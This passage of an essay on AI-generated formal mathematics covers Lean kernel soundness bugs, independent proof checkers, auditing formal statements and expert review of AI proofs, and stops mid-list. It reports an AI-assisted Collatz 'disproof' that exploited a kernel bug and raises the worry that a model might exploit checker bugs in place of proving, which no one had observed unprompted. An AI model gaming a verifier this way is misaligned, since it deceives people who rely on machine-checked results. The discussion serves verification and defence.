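Lean's kernel has not always been correct. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with the help of AI. It exploited a mistake in the kernel. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's disproof did not contain a starting number that never reaches 1.

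Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the mistake a week later in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean users can define new types of object, and a definition may include parameters that the rest of it never uses. The kernel sometimes dropped such parameters without checking them, he wrote, so a user could put nonsense there and get the kernel to accept a proof of False, a statement that is never true. Any statement follows from False, including that the Collatz conjecture fails. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour.

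Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, Rust. Nanoda checked the spot that Lean's kernel missed, but Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated mistake, and that version accepted the form of nonsense in his proof.

Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had let through. He would rather make the kernel smaller. Lean's kernel includes complicated rules for defining new types. Isabelle instead builds such definitions outside its kernel, from a few basic principles, and a mistake there cannot produce a false theorem. Paulson conceded that Isabelle has had bugs too.

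Some evidence against his view came two days later. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reported that nanoda caught every mistake the AI found. A second checker is therefore useful, as long as it is up to date. Fooling both checkers requires finding a mistake in each and writing one false proof that exploits both mistakes. This is much harder than fooling one checker, but Kumar's file shows that it is possible.

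*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in the number of bugs people found in Lean's proof checkers in 2026, once models had become good at finding them. Some people worried that a model asked for a difficult proof might look for a bug instead. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, had not seen a model do this unless somebody told it to.

Mistakes outside the kernel can mislead people too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a tiny nonsense proof next to the blue check marks that normally mean Lean has accepted a result. The fault was in a function that cuts up text, and it affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with 4.33.1, so it was important to have the proof checked by programs that do not depend on that version.

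These programs worked from an export, which is a plain list of definitions and proof steps with nothing in it for a computer to run. Malicious code hidden in the source files could not affect them. The export takes up about 62 gigabytes. By the evening of November 20, Sutherland had these results:

| Checker | How it relates to the official kernel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | | Accepted all 175,187 compiled modules |
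| nanoda | Independent program in Rust | Accepted the full export in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Follows the official design closely | Accepted all 175,187 compiled modules, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche | Independent program with a proof of its own consistency | Accepted the full export in just over three minutes |

These checkers are not equally independent. Lean4lean had copied the official kernel's treatment of new types and so had the same bug in July.

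### A checker with its own proof

In October, de Moura (2026) announced a new program, con-leche, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude wrote it and proved it consistent under Breitner's close supervision. "Consistent" here means that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which is an interpretation that turns each accepted statement into a true statement about sets. No interpretation can make False true, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. The consistency proof rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz "disproof". It also answers the worry that Lean's logic might itself contain a contradiction.

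The guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe. It also depends on Lean's official kernel, which checked the consistency proof, so a kernel bug could in principle have let a faulty proof through. Even a correct program can give wrong answers if there is a bug in the compiler, the software that turns it into machine instructions. To reduce this last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. The two programs rely on different compilers, which are unlikely to have the same bug.

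The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with the latest Lean release neither accepted nor rejected the Riemann proof, because they did not support one type definition that the proof uses. A newer version of con-leche supported the definition and accepted the proof. The joint statement the next day also listed con-ron among the programs that had checked the proof.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a rewritten version of the proof, again made with Claude, of only about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it. These programs are very unlikely to all be wrong about both versions, but mathematicians are still working to understand the proof's ideas.

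### Reading the statement

None of these programs can determine whether the theorem is really the Riemann hypothesis. Fortunately, people can do this without reading the proof. As pengowray, in *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out, two files contain the whole claim, and the other 175,185 are there to support it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts about twenty lines that a person has to read. The most important is Mathlib's statement, which in ordinary language is:

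For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not equal to −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is ½.

The clause with −2(n + 1) excludes the trivial zeros. Without it the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½. A reader also needs to know that Lean's natural numbers start at 0, which makes −2 the first number excluded. If they started at 1, the first would be −4, and −2 would be a counterexample.

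The clause "s is not 1" excludes a point where the zeta function has no value, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. But every function in Lean has a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has one at 1 too. Its construction involves dividing by 1 − s, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0, which produces a meaningless value of about −0.977. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe the project that built this function in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Their first formal statement of the hypothesis did not exclude 1, until Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the problem. If the meaningless value had been 0, that first statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Since the value is not 0, the clause makes no difference, and Artificial Wasteland has a Lean proof of this.

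If either mistake had made the statement false, nobody could have proved it, provided the checkers work. Xena Project gives a similar example for Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and n ≥ 3 is false if the numbers can be 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Such a mistake wastes time, but it does not lead people to believe they have proved the theorem when they haven't.

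Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous. Suppose somebody stating the Riemann hypothesis in Lean was thinking of the sum that first defines the zeta function, and added the condition that the real part of s is greater than 1. The zeta function has no zeros there, so a good student could prove the new statement in an afternoon, and Lean would accept the proof.

The statement also depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which can be tested unusually well. Mathlib includes proofs that its function equals the original sum wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is complex-differentiable everywhere except at 1. These two properties determine its value at every other point. Loeffler and Stoll also used their definitions to prove a theorem of Dirichlet's, which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7.

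### The generalized hypothesis

Alpöge's release also proves a generalized hypothesis about Dirichlet L-functions. These are like the zeta function, but the terms of the sum have coefficients in a repeating pattern, as in 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …. Mathlib defines these functions, but the release supplied its own statements of the hypothesis. The communities' certificate is for the ordinary Riemann hypothesis, whose statement had been public for well over a year, compared with a day for the new statements.

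One of them is that every zero of such a function with a real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part ½. Artificial Wasteland tested what the conditions do by changing them one at a time, and found that "strictly" is essential. To see why, consider the sum over odd numbers only:

1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + … = (1 − 1/2ˢ) × ζ(s).

The first factor is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1, which happens at every whole-number multiple of 2πi/ln 2 (about 9.06i), including s = 0. These are all genuine zeros with real part 0, so a statement that allowed a real part of 0 would be false.

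The release's statement passes this test, but its name can still mislead readers. Sutherland notes that "GRH" (generalized Riemann hypothesis) refers here only to Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians often use the name for a claim about a wider family of functions, which this proof does not cover.

The meaning of a text can change, even if its wording doesn't, when the definitions behind it change. The shorter proof uses a later version of Mathlib than the original. Artificial Wasteland reports that Sutherland compared the two and found that the top-level definitions matched but some lower-level ones differed. He had not formally checked that the versions are equivalent.

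### Valid proofs of something else

In some well-documented cases, a valid proof has answered a different question from the one people had in mind. In late 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved a version of a problem by Paul Erdős about writing large numbers as sums of powers. In that version, 1 counts as a power of every number. A 1996 paper that Erdős co-wrote contains a harder version, in which 1 does not count, and Aristotle's proof left that version open. Lean correctly accepted the proof, but some early readers thought Aristotle had solved the harder problem.

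In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena Project, the code for about 38 of those 290 does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had claimed only that the code went with the papers, but a reader who saw that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that the code proved the paper's main theorem.

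People also overstate what their own proofs establish. When Artificial Wasteland examined its 26 Lean files, six kernels accepted all of them, but 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

A Lean proof may also follow a different argument from the written proof that comes with it. OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up under a suitable outside force, meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the Lean proof of this result with the written one, and argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the two do not correspond. The mismatch does not count against the theorem if its formal statement is right, but it means that the Lean proof does not establish that the written proof, which people will read and learn from, is correct.

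Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result covers all possible texts, so it does not imply that a particular twenty lines are hard to check. Experts had no great difficulty checking Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, for example.

*Asking the Right Question* (2026) reasonably argues that people should leave the proof to the kernel and check only the statement. It also warns that "a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all". This division of labor works best when the statement is short and uses familiar definitions. A new framework introduces its own definitions, which people also have to check.

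The company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups shows how much work it can be to check the definitions behind a formal statement. Groups describe symmetry, and the theorem lists all the finite simple groups, from which every finite group is built. A Xena Project post estimates that the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. According to the post, the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system managed to prove the theorem.

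This is real evidence, but only that the list leaves no group out. If a mistaken definition left one off, the theorem would be false and would have no proof. A definition that was too loose and let in extra groups would leave the theorem true but weaker than people think.

Mistakes like this also become harder to correct over time, because later theorems depend on earlier definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into formal language, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

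### A definition with nothing in it

The simplest way for a definition to go wrong is for nothing to satisfy it. Suppose a machine presents a theory of "tidy" numbers, where a whole number n greater than 1 is tidy if it divides 2ⁿ − 1. The theory includes the theorem that every tidy number is the sum of two squares, and Lean accepts the proof. This looks like ordinary number theory, but there are no tidy numbers:

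1. Suppose n is tidy, and let p be its smallest prime factor. Then p also divides 2ⁿ − 1. That number is odd, so p is odd.
2. Divide 2, 4, 8 and so on by p and look at the remainders. They eventually reach 1, and we can call the first power at which this happens 2ᵈ. There are only p − 1 possible remainders, because 0 never occurs, so d is less than p.
3. After that the remainders repeat, so they equal 1 only at multiples of d. Since 2ⁿ has remainder 1, n must be a multiple of d.
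4. But n has no factor between 1 and p, so d is 1. This means that 2 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p, which is impossible, since p would have to divide 1.

There are no tidy numbers, so the theorem that every tidy number is the sum of two squares has no counterexample and is true. For the same reason, it is true that every tidy number is less than ten and that every tidy number is greater than a billion. The machine could prove any number of such theorems, and they would all be correct but worthless.

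Asking for one example would expose the problem. The obvious candidates fail, since 2 does not divide 3, 3 does not divide 7, and 5 does not divide 31. In Lean, a reviewer can require a proof that at least one tidy number exists. The same test works for a theorem's assumptions, which are useless if nothing can satisfy them all. Rute (2025) listed contradictory assumptions among the tricks that can make an AI's proof look believable, though he thought such tricks were still rare in December 2025.

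The definition may have been a slip. By Fermat's little theorem, every prime number n divides 2ⁿ − 2, so perhaps the 1 should have been a 2 and "tidy" was supposed to mean "prime". With this correction, 2, 3, 5 and 7 are all tidy. Reviewers should also try numbers that ought to fail, in case the definition admits every number. Here 4 and 9 do fail, since 4 does not divide 14 and 9 does not divide 510.

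The corrected definition is still wrong, because 341 is tidy but not prime (it equals 11 × 31). The definition agrees with "prime" for every number from 2 to 340, so someone could test 339 numbers in a row without finding a mistake.

Trying to recover a known theorem works better here. Euclid proved that if a prime divides the product of two numbers, it divides at least one of them. The same claim fails for tidy numbers, because 341 divides 11 × 31 but does not divide 11 or 31. A correct proof assistant would therefore reject any attempted proof of the claim for tidy numbers, and a reviewer who looked into why could find 341.

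Reviewers can use all of these tests on a machine-invented framework, asking for examples and non-examples of each new concept, removing the conditions in its definition one at a time, and checking whether established theorems follow as special cases. But the tests depend on knowing what the answers should be. People can easily see that 341 does not belong among the primes because they had the concept of a prime long before anyone defined a tidy number. With a machine-only concept, reviewers might find a case like 341 and have no way to tell whether it was a mistake or a discovery.

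## What is missing when a proof is known to be correct and nobody understands it?

Within a day of Alpöge's release, mathematicians were confident that the Riemann hypothesis was true. In early December 2026 they still could not explain why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

### What people know about the Riemann proof

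Alpöge did not release a written version. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first said it was too long, at more than 250,000 pages. He later admitted that this figure was a joke and that the true one was about 60,000. At 50 pages a day, reading it would take more than three years. Alpöge added that most of it was probably unnecessary.

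Other people have started to write their own accounts. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The Lean proof leaves nothing unproved, so these gaps are only in the explanation.

An online map of the proof, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into three steps:

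1. Take a sum that measures how far the primes stray from their expected pattern. The proof shows that this sum stays below a limit of roughly √x. The limit does not have to hold everywhere, only on long stretches, such as from 10,000 to a million, that keep occurring however far out one looks.
2. A zero with a real part above ½ would add a wave that grows faster than √x. Somewhere on a late enough stretch, the wave would push the sum over the limit, so there is no such zero.
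3. The zeros are symmetric. If one had real part 0.4, another would have real part 0.6, which the second step rules out. So every nontrivial zero has real part ½.

Number theorists understand the methods of the second and third steps well, but nearly all the difficulty is in the first. They can therefore explain why such a limit would make the hypothesis true, but not why the limit holds.

The first step uses long chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. A chain has about √x links, or about a thousand when x is a million. Claude suggested this length, and Alpöge expected it to astonish other mathematicians.

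The step also draws on an unusual range of subjects, and few people know all of them. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who thinks the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. On the day of the release, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the argument seemed to need the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a large body of theorems and conjectures linking number theory to symmetric functions.

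Understanding the proof may not require any concepts that people lack, however. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians had so far found no new kind of mathematics in it, though he warns that he is not a mathematician himself. He also recalls Tao's remark in March that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Alpöge and Claude seem to have found a new connection. That judgment is provisional until somebody understands the first step, but if it is right, the obstacles are the proof's length and breadth, which people should be able to overcome.

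Many mathematicians are interested in the proof. On December 1, hundreds crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the proof's ideas will take years.

### Two AI proofs that experts have read

Experts made faster progress with an earlier proof, one of the results in OpenAI's October 6 release. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377 results in the release, and Huiberts's *This is normal bad work* (2026) counts 372. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it* (2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari found "tremendous ideas" in the papers but called them "atrociously written" and noted that some were wrong. Huiberts argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a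 duty to explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known, but OpenAI largely left that work to its readers.

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis stood out among the results. Under this hypothesis, there is a fixed number c, less than 1, such that no zero of the zeta function has a real part greater than c. Under the full Riemann hypothesis, c can be ½. Before October, mathematicians could not rule out an infinite sequence of zeros with real parts approaching 1.

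For any such c, the estimate of the number of primes up to x is off by at most roughly xᶜ. If c were 0.9, the error for x = 10¹⁰⁰ would be at most about 10⁹⁰, ignoring some smaller factors. The full hypothesis lowers this limit to about 10⁵⁰. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that the weaker limit already gives most of the consequences of the full hypothesis.

Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech were among the number theorists who worked through the proof. The two had an advantage because it relied partly on techniques they had pioneered. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to require new concepts, but the readers found none. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". A proof assistant could have confirmed the theorem without revealing this, because its kernel contains no information about which combinations of ideas people would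 find surprising.

Six weeks later, the Riemann proof made the quasi-Riemann hypothesis a trivial consequence, because c can now be ½. The October proof therefore no longer adds to what is known about primes, but number theorists can still learn more from it than from the November proof because they can see how it works.

An AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in November. The proof has a Lean certificate, and people have read it. The conjecture is about how many bits of its input a computer has to read. If a quantum computer makes T reads, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. The conjecture is that if a low-degree polynomial like this stays between 0 and 1 and varies noticeably from one input to another, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on it.

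Both conditions on the polynomial matter. The average of a million bits has no influential bit, but it hardly varies, since it is very close to ½ for almost every input. When the value varies, an ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the most influential one that remains, and so on until the unread bits make little difference. The number of bits it needs grows only as a fixed power of T. So a quantum computer usually cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

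Aaronson reported that experts had gone through the proof and understood it. He and Andris Ambainis had worked out years earlier what the conjecture would imply for quantum computers if it were true, so the certificate alone was enough to establish that consequence. By reading the proof, the experts could also learn why an influential bit has to exist, and that explanation might help with a different problem.

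### Does a proof have to be understood?

Philosophers argued about this long before AI systems could prove anything difficult. *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) begins with Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that people can recognize and reproduce it, even if it is long and hard.

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions match. They reduced the problem to more cases than anyone could realistically read through, and had a computer check them.

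The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians know the four-color theorem partly by experiment. They relied on the result of a computer program, so their knowledge depends on whether the machine worked properly, much as a physicist's depends on an instrument. He imagined Martian mathematicians whose colleague Simon is so brilliant that they begin to accept results because "Simon says" so. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better grounds for trusting the computer.

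Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. Ordinary proofs also depend on facts about the world, since a reader who reaches page 200 relies on memory or notes to know that page 3 was correct. Tymoczko identified a real feature of computer proofs, but it makes them different only in degree. Several independent programs have checked the Riemann proof more thoroughly than referees check most published theorems.

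In *After Math*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) make a different objection, which doesn't depend on doubting the computer. They discuss OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, and accept that a Lean proof "secures certainty". They call this the logical notion of proof, and distinguish it from the intelligible notion, which also requires ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use. The two used to go together, because nobody could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without grasping some of the ideas behind it. De Toffoli and Duede think a real solution needs both. They apply the same standard to people, citing the geometer William Thurston, whose major insights came with incomplete proofs that critics feared would hold up later work.

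De Toffoli and Duede add in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Each mathematician can in principle check every step, but most have never gone through Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and accept it because experts do. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks on the Riemann proof. They have to trust the checking programs, but not Alpöge, Claude or a referee.

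Whether to call 17 million lines of Lean a "proof" is partly a choice of words, and it doesn't affect what anyone should believe about primes. The natural reply to De Toffoli and Duede is that correctness is settled either way and understanding can come later. There are good precedents. In 1799, Paolo Ruffini almost proved, in 500 pages, that no formula of the familiar kind solves every equation of degree five. Most mathematicians ignored him. In 1824, Niels Henrik Abel proved it in six pages. The Riemann proof has already become much shorter too, though a shorter Lean proof isn't necessarily easier to understand.

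Understanding does not always follow, because somebody has to want to do the work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a theorem he announced on the last slide of a talk and never wrote up. He had hoped a younger mathematician would turn it into a proper theory, but he now thinks that by claiming the result he removed anyone's incentive to do so.

Tao (2026) posted a similar worry about the Navier–Stokes problem on September 3, five days before OpenAI announced its proof. Engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience what their fluid simulations can do, so an answer would not change much for them. Mathematicians valued the problem mainly for what they would learn by solving it, and an AI solution that taught them little could spoil it as a source of further advances. The Riemann hypothesis is famous enough that people will keep working on the proof,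 but many of the other results in OpenAI's October release may never be read by anyone as well prepared as Radziwiłł or Dunn.

### From a first proof to a textbook

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes what has to happen before a solution becomes part of mathematics. He starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and keeps finding ways in which it falls short. Many solutions would be wrong, so somebody has to check them. A correct one might be incomprehensible, so somebody has to explain it. He ends up with five stages:

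1. Generation: a person or machine produces a proof.
2. Verification: people or programs establish that it is correct.
3. Exposition: an author explains it clearly.
4. Acceptance: other mathematicians referee it, absorb it and use it in their own work.
5. Canonicalization: the result enters textbooks in its natural form, with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Tao calls the work of the last three stages digestion. It can take a long time. Cauchy's limits came about 150 years after Newton's first version of calculus. Tao thinks canonicalization is the most valuable stage and the hardest to speed up with AI. He also points out that AI systems learned mathematics from the results of this process.

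On November 20, mathematicians had three new AI-assisted results, which Tao ranked from most to least digested. The first was a proof that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can blow up without any outside force. It came with a readable paper. The second was a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Its strategy was clear, but the paper still needed a proper rewrite. The Riemann proof came last, though Tao noted that it at least has a human author who can help explain it.

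An idea that people have digested can be short enough to explain over the phone. In September, Tristan Buckmaster explained to Tao how he and Alpöge had made fluids blow up with the help of an outside force (Tao 2026). They start with a smooth flow and add small, rapid ripples in one place. The slow part of the flow amplifies the ripples exponentially, but the ripples barely affect the slow part. At the right moment the ripples take over, and the process begins again with even faster ones. A specialist who has heard this explanation knows what each part of the proof is for, although the explanation is not itself a proof.

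Tao warns that good writing can also hide how a proof works. AI systems produce nearly perfect grammar and formatting, but they often dwell on trivial steps and pass quickly over the new ones. A human author who struggled with a step usually leaves signs that show readers where to slow down, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma. As a young man, Tao filled the margins of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. He thinks struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought. If an AI system had polished the writing, he might have read the paper faster but learned less from it.

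This is one mathematician's experience, and many readers have given up on badly written papers without learning anything. It would be worth testing whether people learn less from polished proofs. But the warning about hidden difficulty applies strongly to Lean files, where the line containing the main idea looks like any other. The people mapping the Riemann proof had to work out for themselves that the first step was the hard one.

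Tao suggests that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would call a proof incomplete if no human can explain it, even if a computer has verified it. The Riemann proof was incomplete by that standard in November. Alpöge regards it as only one step and has promised to write it up properly. Tao's rule is a sensible way to decide who has finished their work, but it would be a poor way to decide what is true, because people can safely rely on the theorem before anyone can give the talk.

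He also wants mathematicians to give more credit for digestion and less for being first. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes academic credit for "motivated explanations", comparable to the credit traditionally given for new proofs. Some students at Caltech took up a similar goal after they changed their plans for a contest in which teams would use AI to solve open problems. Several thousand people had signed a letter against the contest. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the organizers and some of their critics then agreed to look for new proofs of old results instead. One candidate on their list is a 1963 proof that is more than 250 pages long and fills an entire journal issue.

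### What understanding adds to checking

Some uses of a theorem depend only on its being true. In 1976, Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that is always right if the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions holds. Eric Bach later showed that, under the same assumption, testing a number n requires running the test only with the whole numbers from 2 up to 2(ln n)². For n near 10¹⁰⁰, that limit is about 106,000. The November certificate removed the assumption without anyone having to understand the proof.

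Other uses depend on the argument. Enayat describes a 1999 essay by Yehuda Rav, who held that proofs contain methods, distinctions and connections that are not in the theorem. Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that instantly tells mathematicians whether any statement is true. He thought it would be a disaster, because new ideas come from trying to prove theorems. Attempts to prove Goldbach's conjecture, for example, have all failed, but they produced methods that number theorists now use on many other problems.

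Bessis says that one of his best theorems was easy to prove once he had found the right definitions, which was the hard part. He later used one of those definitions to solve a classical problem in his field. A certificate for the first theorem would have contained that definition without identifying it as the part worth keeping.

Understanding an argument also lets people ask how far it extends. Alpöge's proof covers Dirichlet L-functions, and he expects the method to work for a wider family. The certificate provides no evidence either way. Someone who understood the first step could identify which properties of Dirichlet L-functions it uses and check whether the other functions in the family share them. Woodward associates grasping with "what if things had been different?" questions like these.

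One way to practice is to apply a new argument to an old problem. Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, suggests this for arguments about Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros of Dirichlet L-functions very close to 1. The old problem concerns the number systems made by adding the square root of a negative whole number to the fractions. Mathematicians proved decades ago that in exactly nine of these systems, the analogues of whole numbers factor into primes in only one way. Because the answer is known, people can concentrate on how the new arguments work, and Tao wants them to use AI to improve their own understanding.

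Understanding a proof can also reveal that a valid result is not what it seems. Someone who read the proof that every tidy number is the sum of two squares would notice that it doesn't depend on anything about squares and would work just as well for any other property of tidy numbers.

Number theorists apply a similar test to claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1936, Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that has the same kind of symmetry as the zeta function but also has zeros that break the pattern the hypothesis predicts. Unlike the zeta function, theirs does not equal a product with one factor for each prime. An argument that used only the symmetry must contain a mistake, because it would also prove something false about their function. Alpöge's proof passes this test even in outline, because its first step starts from a sum over the primes that has no counterpart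 for their function.

For the Riemann hypothesis, this adds little to what the kernels have established, because the formal statement is short and uses definitions that people have tested for years. It would add much more if a machine had also invented the definitions. A reviewer who could follow the argument might notice that it never used one of the conditions in a definition, and ask whether the condition was unnecessary or the definition was wrong.

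## How well do experts judge work they could not have produced?

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős made in 1946. Nobody had found the argument in 80 years, but experts confirmed it quickly. Nine mathematicians from outside the company went through the disproof and published a shorter version with their comments, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

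### The unit distance conjecture

The problem is to place n points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points has n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid has almost 2n. Erdős found a better way to use a grid. In a grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edges has 16 others at distance √65. These include the one 8 across and 1 up and the one 7 across and 4 up, because 8² + 1² and 7² + 4² are both 65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns this distance into one unit, so a large grid has nearly 8n such pairs.

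Other distances work even better in larger grids, so the number of pairs per point grows without limit, but very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε > 0, the number of pairs is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model proved this false for some fixed ε.

Its construction generalizes the grid. Mathematicians can treat grid points as complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Here 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which lies one unit from 0. Adding this number to any point therefore gives another point one unit away. Erdős used only this number system for his grid and got more of these unit steps by using more primes.

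The model instead kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems, which also contain numbers such as √5 and √13. In the nine mathematicians' version, the single prime 101 splits into f pairs of factors, where f grows with the size of the system. Each pair offers a choice, so the number of unit steps grows exponentially with f. The number of points also grows exponentially, so the number of steps is a fixed power of the number of points. For example, with 1,000ᶠ points and 2ᶠ steps from each point, the number of steps would be about the number of points to the power 0.1. The true figures are far less favorable, and the version in the companion paper guarantees only an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any ε above zero disproves the conjecture.

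### What the nine mathematicians added

The companion paper gives a complete proof in a few pages. Will Sawin noticed that one prime was enough where the model had used many. The group also traced several of the ideas to earlier papers, some of which the model's write-up had not properly credited.

OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the relevant number theory, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that he did not have the background to assess it in detail, so checking the proof evidently required knowledge of the subject as well as general mathematical ability.

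Victor Wang thought that reviewers might have been less willing to check the details if the final proof had been a bit longer. Willing reviewers are already hard to find for less famous results. Tao describes dozens of AI-generated proofs on a website that collects Erdős's problems. Many are probably correct, but no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for a substantial number of them.

The disproof was probably not beyond human ability. Most experts believed the conjecture, so few of them looked for a counterexample. Those who did had little encouragement because, as Sawin explains, any single number system gives essentially the same result as Erdős's grid. Jacob Tsimerman briefly tried to build a counterexample and thought of using larger and larger number systems, but such constructions are intimidating and often fail. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the nine authors'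 expertise would have found the counterexample if they had spent as much time looking as they spent on the model's solution.

Gowers suggests counting the hints experts would need to reconstruct a proof, as a measure of how far it is from what people could have produced. For this proof the list seems short: look for a counterexample, generalize Erdős's grid, and try a sequence of growing number systems while keeping the primes bounded. He guesses that a celebrated proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz about a related problem would need a longer list. Gowers admits that he is speculating, but his idea helps explain why the review went well, since experts who can rebuild an argument from a few hints don't have to rely on the author's version of it.

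Wood also warns that one success does not show how often AI systems have wrongly claimed a proof. She expects that convincing people will often be easier for them than finding a correct argument. OpenAI's October release later lost three papers to a sign error, according to the Xena Project.

### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

The First Proof project also counts the failures. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not yet published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. The organizers gave the problems to four AI systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs that university teams had built around publicly available models. The systems had 24 hours and no human help. Because of a technical fault, one system produced nothing for one problem, which left 39 solutions.

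Thirty experts graded these solutions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written which. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The experts considered a mathematical error minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction.

Together, the four systems produced passing solutions to seven of the ten problems. The best single system passed six, and 17 of the 39 solutions passed overall. On a problem about random processes, one system used a different approach from the human authors and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated its solution essentially flawless, so experts can approve an argument that differs from the one they know.

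The failed solutions had several kinds of fault:

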